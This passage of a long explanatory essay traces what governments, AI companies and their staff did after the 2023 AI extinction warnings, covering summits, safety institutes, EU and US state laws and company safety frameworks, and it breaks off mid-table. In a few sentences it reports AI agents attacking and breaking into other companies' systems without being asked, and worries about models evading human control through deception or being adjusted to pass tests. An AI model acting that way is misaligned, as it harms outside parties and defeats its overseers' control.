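Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and later summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. That news seems to have prompted more searches about regulation than the warnings signed by hundreds of eminent people did, though search data are erratic and people can worry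 without using Google.

### An evening at Harvard

A sympathetic audience is easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers people gave before and after the event.

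About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by only one, from 50 to 70 per cent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

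Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who said they had known a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the general finding that a speaker's credibility matters most to people who have not yet formed a view, though two experts are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

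The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because he did not convince them. The study had no comparison group, and Soares helped to write the paper. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of interested newcomers for at least a few minutes, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have come.

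### Opinion outside the lecture hall

Americans became more concerned about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The share was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The rise coincided with the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, but also with the months in which millions of people first used a chatbot. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the rise the warnings caused.

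Many people agree, when asked, that the risk of extinction from AI matters. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters endorsed the wording of the extinction statement in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Kestin and Soares report that about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did so in 2024. But agreeing takes little effort and does not show that a person thinks about the subject regularly. When Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

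AI experts are, on the whole, more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of adults. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts rated scenarios drawn from a list of 71. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

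The insiders who warned in 2023 were therefore not typical of their field, and someone who knew only their names might overestimate how frightened their colleagues were. But an optimistic expert may still see a serious danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to a question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 16 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent, which would normally be an unacceptable risk of collapse for a bridge.

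In Seismic's survey, 42 per cent of people said that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent said that they did. This is a suspicion of reporting bias, but an executive's warning can still persuade people who hold it. The convict in the 1966 experiment overcame distrust by arguing against his own interest. Many of Altman's listeners, however, thought that he was serving his own interest.

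None of these studies isolates the effect of the speaker. Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the headlines, and Field changed the author and the argument together. A direct test would give people the same warning under Hinton's name, Altman's name or an unknown person's name. If a name mattered about as much as expertise did in the review of health claims on social media (0.20 standard deviations), researchers would need roughly 400 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

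## What governments did after the 2023 warnings

The effect of the 2023 warnings on the public is hard to measure, but heads of government sometimes say whom they listened to. On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, read out the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks, leaders had a responsibility to act. Like a listener who trusts a statement more because it goes against the speaker's interests, he gave weight to the warning even from company heads, whose motives critics trusted least.

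Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament six weeks earlier, on 13 September. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023), she also said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, as Hinton and Bengio had been saying since the spring.

### What was already under way

Politicians may quote a warning to justify what they already planned to do, so dates are better evidence of a warning's influence than quotations. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and von der Leyen traced it to a promise she had made before taking office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks on 26 January 2023 because Congress had asked for one in 2020. British ministers planned a taskforce on large AI models in March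 2023, before the pause letter became public, and gave it £100 million in April. The warnings started none of these projects, but they could still change what officials did with them.

### Sunak and the signatories

Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

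The dates in that story don't fit, because the extinction statement did not come out until 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported that day in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Sunak may have known that the three men had already signed it privately, or the witnesses may have remembered two conversations as one.

In a joint statement issued on the day of their meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), Sunak and the three executives listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". Concern about extinction had therefore reached the prime minister's office at least six days before the famous sentence about it appeared. It could have come from the pause letter, Hinton's resignation or anything the executives had told officials privately, since all of these came earlier.

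Sunak reposted the 30 May statement the next day and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*. Within a week his adviser Matt Clifford, who was helping to set up the taskforce, gave a similar warning, which The Irish Times reported in *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 12 June he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all".

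The warnings were not the reason the taskforce got its £100 million, but they probably changed how it spent the money. Sunak's choice of chairman may be the most telling evidence. Ian Hogarth, an investor whose holdings included Anthropic, had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that companies were in a dangerous race towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. Sunak put him in charge in June. In April ministers had described the taskforce largely as a way for Britain to build and adopt advanced AI. Under Hogarth it became a team that tested other people's models for dangers.

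Sunak also had economic and diplomatic motives. He told the October audience that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. With Britain outside the European Union, he had few other subjects on which he could bring the American and Chinese governments together.

### The Bletchley summit

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak pressed other governments to accept in writing that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The governments at the summit agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable models had the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they did not mention extinction. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and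 China, signed the declaration, according to a UK Government (2023) press release.

The Declaration committed its signatories to study the risks and keep talking. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) went slightly further. In it, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies recognised the importance of working together on tests of new models. China was not among them. It was much easier to get China to agree that a danger existed than to let foreigners examine Chinese systems, and most of the other governments had no companies at the frontier to examine.

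When the summit ended, TIME credited it with "limited, but meaningful, progress" in the headline to Perrigo (2023), *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, pointed out that nobody had been sure beforehand that the summit would produce any concrete announcements.

Governments have kept meeting since then, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but their focus has moved away from safety. The hosts of the last two meetings dropped "safety" from the title. In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called the change in British policy a sharp turn.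 The article also describes a less prominent measure from 2023 that is still in use, a code of conduct written by the G7 group of rich democracies. Companies report through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how they follow the code. The G7 began that work in Hiroshima on 19 to 21 May 2023, before the extinction statement.

### Bengio's report

Von der Leyen and Sunak both asked for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the state of climate science for governments. At Bletchley the British government gave the job to Bengio. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister introduced him as "one of the 'Godfathers of AI'", the phrase newspapers had used for him and Hinton since the spring.

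Yoshua Bengio published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, with 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A second full report followed in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* assesses what AI systems can do, what might go wrong and how well the known safeguards work. It has to set out any disagreements among the experts, and it makes no policy recommendations.

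Bengio's report is the measure most directly connected to the people who gave the warnings, since he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. It also suits their expertise because, unlike the Franck Report, it presents evidence without recommending policy. The drawback is that a government can praise the report without acting on it or having to explain why.

### Testing by permission

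On 2 November 2023 the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. Sunak had given the reason a week earlier, saying that only the developers were testing their models and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He also refused to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

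So the institute had to test models that companies could refuse to hand over. In May the three executives had agreed to "early or priority access", a phrase nobody had defined. According to TIME, officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that store everything a network has learned, and the companies refused because anyone with the weights has the product. The officials found they could run their tests through an ordinary chat window, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They then worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the testing or to make individual testers identify themselves.

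By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It often did not disclose its results or whether the companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell if the testing had made any model safer. Officials thought it better to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and lose access.

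Sunak's question was fair in 2023, when even the developers could not predict what their next models would do. It becomes a weaker reason for waiting each year that the institute succeeds. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still lists no bill on frontier AI.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and purpose, as it had worked on biological, chemical and cyber attacks from the start. Henry de Zoete, its director in 2026, had led both the institute's creation and the Bletchley summit as a Downing Street adviser, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete* (UK Government).

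The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit, as IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reported. The institute was part of NIST. It had about a tenth of the British institute's budget and worked in offices that TIME called mouldy. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to see their models before release. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

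### The American executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The provision most relevant to the 2023 warnings required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. It applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, which are individual additions and multiplications.

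Training a language model usually takes about six operations for each connection in the network and each fragment of text it learns from. A model with a trillion connections would therefore reach the limit after about 17 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold in Biden's rule was roughly five times higher, and the rule applied to nothing on the market when he signed it. Biden's officials had adopted computing power as the yardstick, as Altman suggested to the Senate, along with his emphasis on future models, but they asked for reports where he had asked for licences. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body in September 2023, but Congress has never passed their proposal.

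Some evidence suggests that the warnings influenced the order. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had met at the White House on 4 May, and in July seven companies made voluntary promises there about testing. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception. That worry came from Bostrom, Russell and the people who repeated their argument in 2023, and it was not a normal concern of American technology policy before then. Fiction may have influenced Biden too. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found in it "plenty more to worry about".

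President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and this one had lasted less than fifteen months. Its limit of 10²⁶ operations lasted longer, because legislators in California and Utah, and later the sponsors of a bill in Congress, copied it.

### What Brussels added

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI mainly by its use. It set strict requirements for programs that sort job applicants but had almost nothing on models that could sort applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. The Future of Life Institute was already lobbying for rules on such general-purpose models, and European governments began to add some in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

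The pause letter appeared while the European Parliament was still working on the AI Act. On 17 April 2023, twelve members involved in writing the Act took the unusual step of replying in public. They thought parts of the letter were alarmist, but they agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules designed for it. They also asked von der Leyen and Biden to call a world summit.

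Supporters of binding rules for general-purpose AI models nearly failed to get them into the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must protect these models from theft and report serious incidents. The pause letter set its limit at GPT-4, which falls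 between the European and American thresholds.

The governments at Bletchley had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the preamble to the Act repeats those ten words in a passage on dangers that international bodies had identified. The legislators also listed models that copy themselves, a danger that Joy and Altman had both raised. The drafters had therefore absorbed the vocabulary of the warnings, but they might have included general-purpose models anyway, because the success of ChatGPT gave them an obvious reason to do so.

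Bengio also chaired one of the groups that wrote the July 2025 code of practice, which sets out how providers can satisfy the new duties.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Next Web described the new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A 3 per cent fine would be €600 million for a company with annual sales of €20 billion. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), legislators postponed the Act's older duties, which cover high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules that the 2023 debates helped to shape are therefore in force before most of the rules Brussels had originally planned, partly because they burden only a few large companies.

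### California's veto and the laws that followed

The proposed law most closely linked to the warnings was California's SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, to be able to shut the model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. LeCun, Ng and OpenAI opposed the bill, although Altman had earlier asked for licences.

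The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection is sound, but it is an argument for covering more models. Most of the companies also had their offices in the state Newsom governed.

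Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They do not have to build in a complete shutdown or hire auditors, and the highest penalty is $1 million a violation. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, compared with the Commission's 3 per cent.

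New York and Illinois followed. New York opened its register of large developers in November 2026. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in revenue must register by 1 January 2027, publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois adopted SB 315 in 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster analyzed that July in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

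In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had worked at Google, proposed an AI bill that would require safety plans and incident reports and protect whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later unseated a senator from his own party with 69.5 per cent of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he will try again to pass the legislation.

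The companies' trade groups would prefer one national rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. As of the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

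The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. She also wants companies to disclose when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her party won both houses of Congress in November. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, although some may have been concerned about local data centres rather than extinction.

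The warnings of 2023 had some influence on the state laws, since Wiener's second bill grew out of his first. How much is harder to say, because legislators in 2026 also had to consider the companies' own safety incidents, which they could understand without Hinton's help.

### The White House accord

In August 2026 the Trump administration was circulating a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation through which the AI companies would police one another. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) instead signed a White House accord on "super intelligence".

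The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). These measures are all voluntary, and no court can enforce them. The Associated Press reported the agreement under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The White House was considering whether to give the promises legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

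Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards and "will aim to" have independent directors review its compliance. The companies hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement very different from the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023.

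The accord is also weak evidence that the 2023 warnings had influence. The same president had revoked Biden's order, and his administration had opposed Fiefia's bill that February, so any warnings that changed his mind were more recent.

### Where each measure stands on the scale

| Measure | Highest level reached | Evidence that the 2023 warnings mattered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
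| Bletchley Declaration | Published reply | Strong | Never enforceable; later summits moved to other subjects |
| British institute | Money | Strong for its purpose, weak for its first £100 million | Working under a new name |
| American institute | Money | Moderate | Renamed in 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Organisation | Strong | Second full report published in February 2026 |
| Biden's executive order | Binding rule | Moderate | Revoked in January 2025 |
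| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding rule | Moderate | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | None, because of the veto | Strong | Dead |
| State laws since 2025 | Binding rule | Indirect | California's in force; New York's begins in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Published promise | Weak | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

The evidence that the warnings influenced governments is strongest for non-binding measures. Officials who wanted a summit or a report had good reason to name the famous scientists who inspired it, but so many people shape a binding law that the effect of any one warning is hard to identify.

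By early December 2026 no government had imposed the pause requested in March 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT two days after the pause letter became public, but over OpenAI's handling of personal data. The block did not cover the training of larger models, and the authority lifted it four weeks later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next flagship model for at least six weeks. The company made that decision itself, and Amodei was still asking for a law.

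## What companies and their employees did after the 2023 warnings

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November 2026, three and a half years after he, Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement. It seems to be the first time since then that any of the three delayed training a leading model without a recent accident as the reason. In the intervening years, their companies promised to test their models and to stop if the dangers outgrew the safeguards, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. Meanwhile, the industry spent more than ever on data centres, and some employees had to risk most of their savings to voice their objections.

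### Promises in Washington and Seoul

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect model weights, and to share what they learned about risks. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies had to do little at first, because the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available.

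Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so the low score partly measures secrecy, but the public could not tell whether a company was withholding details or neglecting security.

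At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was the closest any group of AI companies had come to accepting a pause. But each company could choose its own limit, test its own models and judge its own safeguards.

### How a threshold works

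Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three frameworks follow roughly the same procedure, with differences in detail.

1. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving people with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability, usually with some margin, because a test can miss what a determined user would find.
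3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards ready before release. For the most dangerous abilities, it needs them before it continues development.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for biological weapons. It added filters to block dangerous answers, tightened the protection of the model's weights, and released the model the same day. The threshold led to added safeguards without stopping the release, as a company that had prepared in time would hope.

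At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group advised, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A board's power over a popular chief executive also has limits. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The directors had not cited safety as the reason, so the employees' threat is weak evidence of how they viewed the risks. But the episode suggests that if a board stopped a profitable model over the chief executive's objections, it would have trouble making the decision last.

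### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would determine the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

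This is the familiar argument for a law that binds everyone, and it may be correct. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A pause hurts a company most when rivals are close behind, and the new wording removed the obligation in that situation. Anthropic replaced it with published safety plans and risk reports, which help outsiders criticise the company but do not oblige it to stop.

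The warnings had done little to slow investment by 2026. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for that year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, about $2 billion a day, the four companies would spend the $10 million Musk gave for safety research in 2015 in just over seven minutes.

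Much of this money pays for computers that run existing models rather than train new ones, and Amazon's spending also includes warehouses. Meta's leaders had not joined the warnings. But Google owns Hassabis's laboratory, Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and all three laboratories needed the computers.

### Altman's changing position on rules

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models. At his second hearing, on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would be, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The licensing he had proposed was also a form of prior approval, but it was meant only for systems much more powerful than those of 2023, and Cruz had described something heavier.

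OpenAI asked for binding rules again in September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Altman may have changed his mind each time because the facts had changed. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems. The political climate had also changed. In 2025 Altman addressed a Republican Senate that wanted to beat China, but by September 2026 even a company that disliked regulation had reason to help write it.

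The executives' political donations are harder to explain as a response to danger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict rules for AI. His donation is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 testimony, though Brockman was spending his own money and not OpenAI's. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pledge to pause. Giving money to people who want a law is consistent with its refusal to stop alone.

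### The price of criticising OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling machines much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received close to that much. Both men left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

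Few former employees had been so blunt. One reason, Vox soon reported, was that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to the shares, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI released former employees from the terms within days.

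Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, had refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal went against his financial interest as clearly as any act in the history of these warnings, and it was much easier to interpret than a wealthy founder's statement. Because of the agreements, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of people who had signed.

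On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

The 13 signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four things:

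- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks openly, if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information to the public after other ways have failed

### Laws for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers part of what they wanted. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and tell those who use it each month what the company has done about their report. Employees may also go to the state's attorney general or federal officials if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a catastrophic risk, even if it has broken no law.

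But the protection against retaliation applies only to employees whose work includes assessing or managing such dangers, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the public. An engineer who happened to find a problem in another team's model might therefore be unprotected.

In Europe, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect staff who report serious AI dangers, even if no law has been broken. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that American legislation on AI had largely stalled.

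### From 13 signatures to more than 1,100

In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton signed even though he had thought in 2023 that it was naive to expect a halt. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called on the US government to pace the technology's growth, according to Bloomberg's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to pace tech growth* (July 2026). Each of them probably risked less than the 13 had, but as a group they are harder to dismiss, because they could see unreleased models and many presumably owned shares that a slowdown might have made less valuable.

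That September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called such fear the company's real marketing department. The charge fits Coxon badly, since he gave up shares whose value the marketing might have raised. Hubinger kept his job, so his estimate is open to the same suspicion as an executive's, though he may think he can reduce the danger most from inside the company.

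### Amodei calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to.

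He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Most of the 2023 predictions had no date, but the period he gave ends in September 2027. His prediction is still hard to refute, because he said only that a swarm could become capable of this. He gave two reasons, and neither was the employees' letter or anyone else's warning.

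Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, as some bank regulators have at the banks they supervise. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, the evaluators were to get desks, badges and company laptops.

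The second step may break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product, so Amodei wanted the government's help. Altman replied that companies could start without an exemption.

Amodei also defended his 2023 refusal to support a pause. He wrote that the models of that time could not deceive people or act for themselves to any serious extent, so trying to make them safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the pause letter's signatories had also wanted the six months for writing shared safety rules and setting up auditors and regulators, none of which required a better model. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate.

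### How his rivals answered

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, backed independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

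None of the three laboratory heads had signed the pause letter in 2023, so this was a real change, though it required fairly little sacrifice. International Business Times pointed out that Anthropic was renting data-centre capacity from Musk, which gave him a commercial reason to be friendly. Altman told Fortune that day that safety concerns made it "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year. But his finance chief had told employees only a month earlier that a listing might come as early as 2027, so he was giving up little.

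In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An industry-wide slowdown would help it stay ahead. This is a reason to let someone else decide whether to slow down, which Amodei also said he wanted, at least in part.

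Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without either government's support, companies could fully carry out only the first of Amodei's three steps on their own.

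### Pauses after accidents

AI companies interrupted their own work at least four times in the second half of 2026.

| Company | When | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
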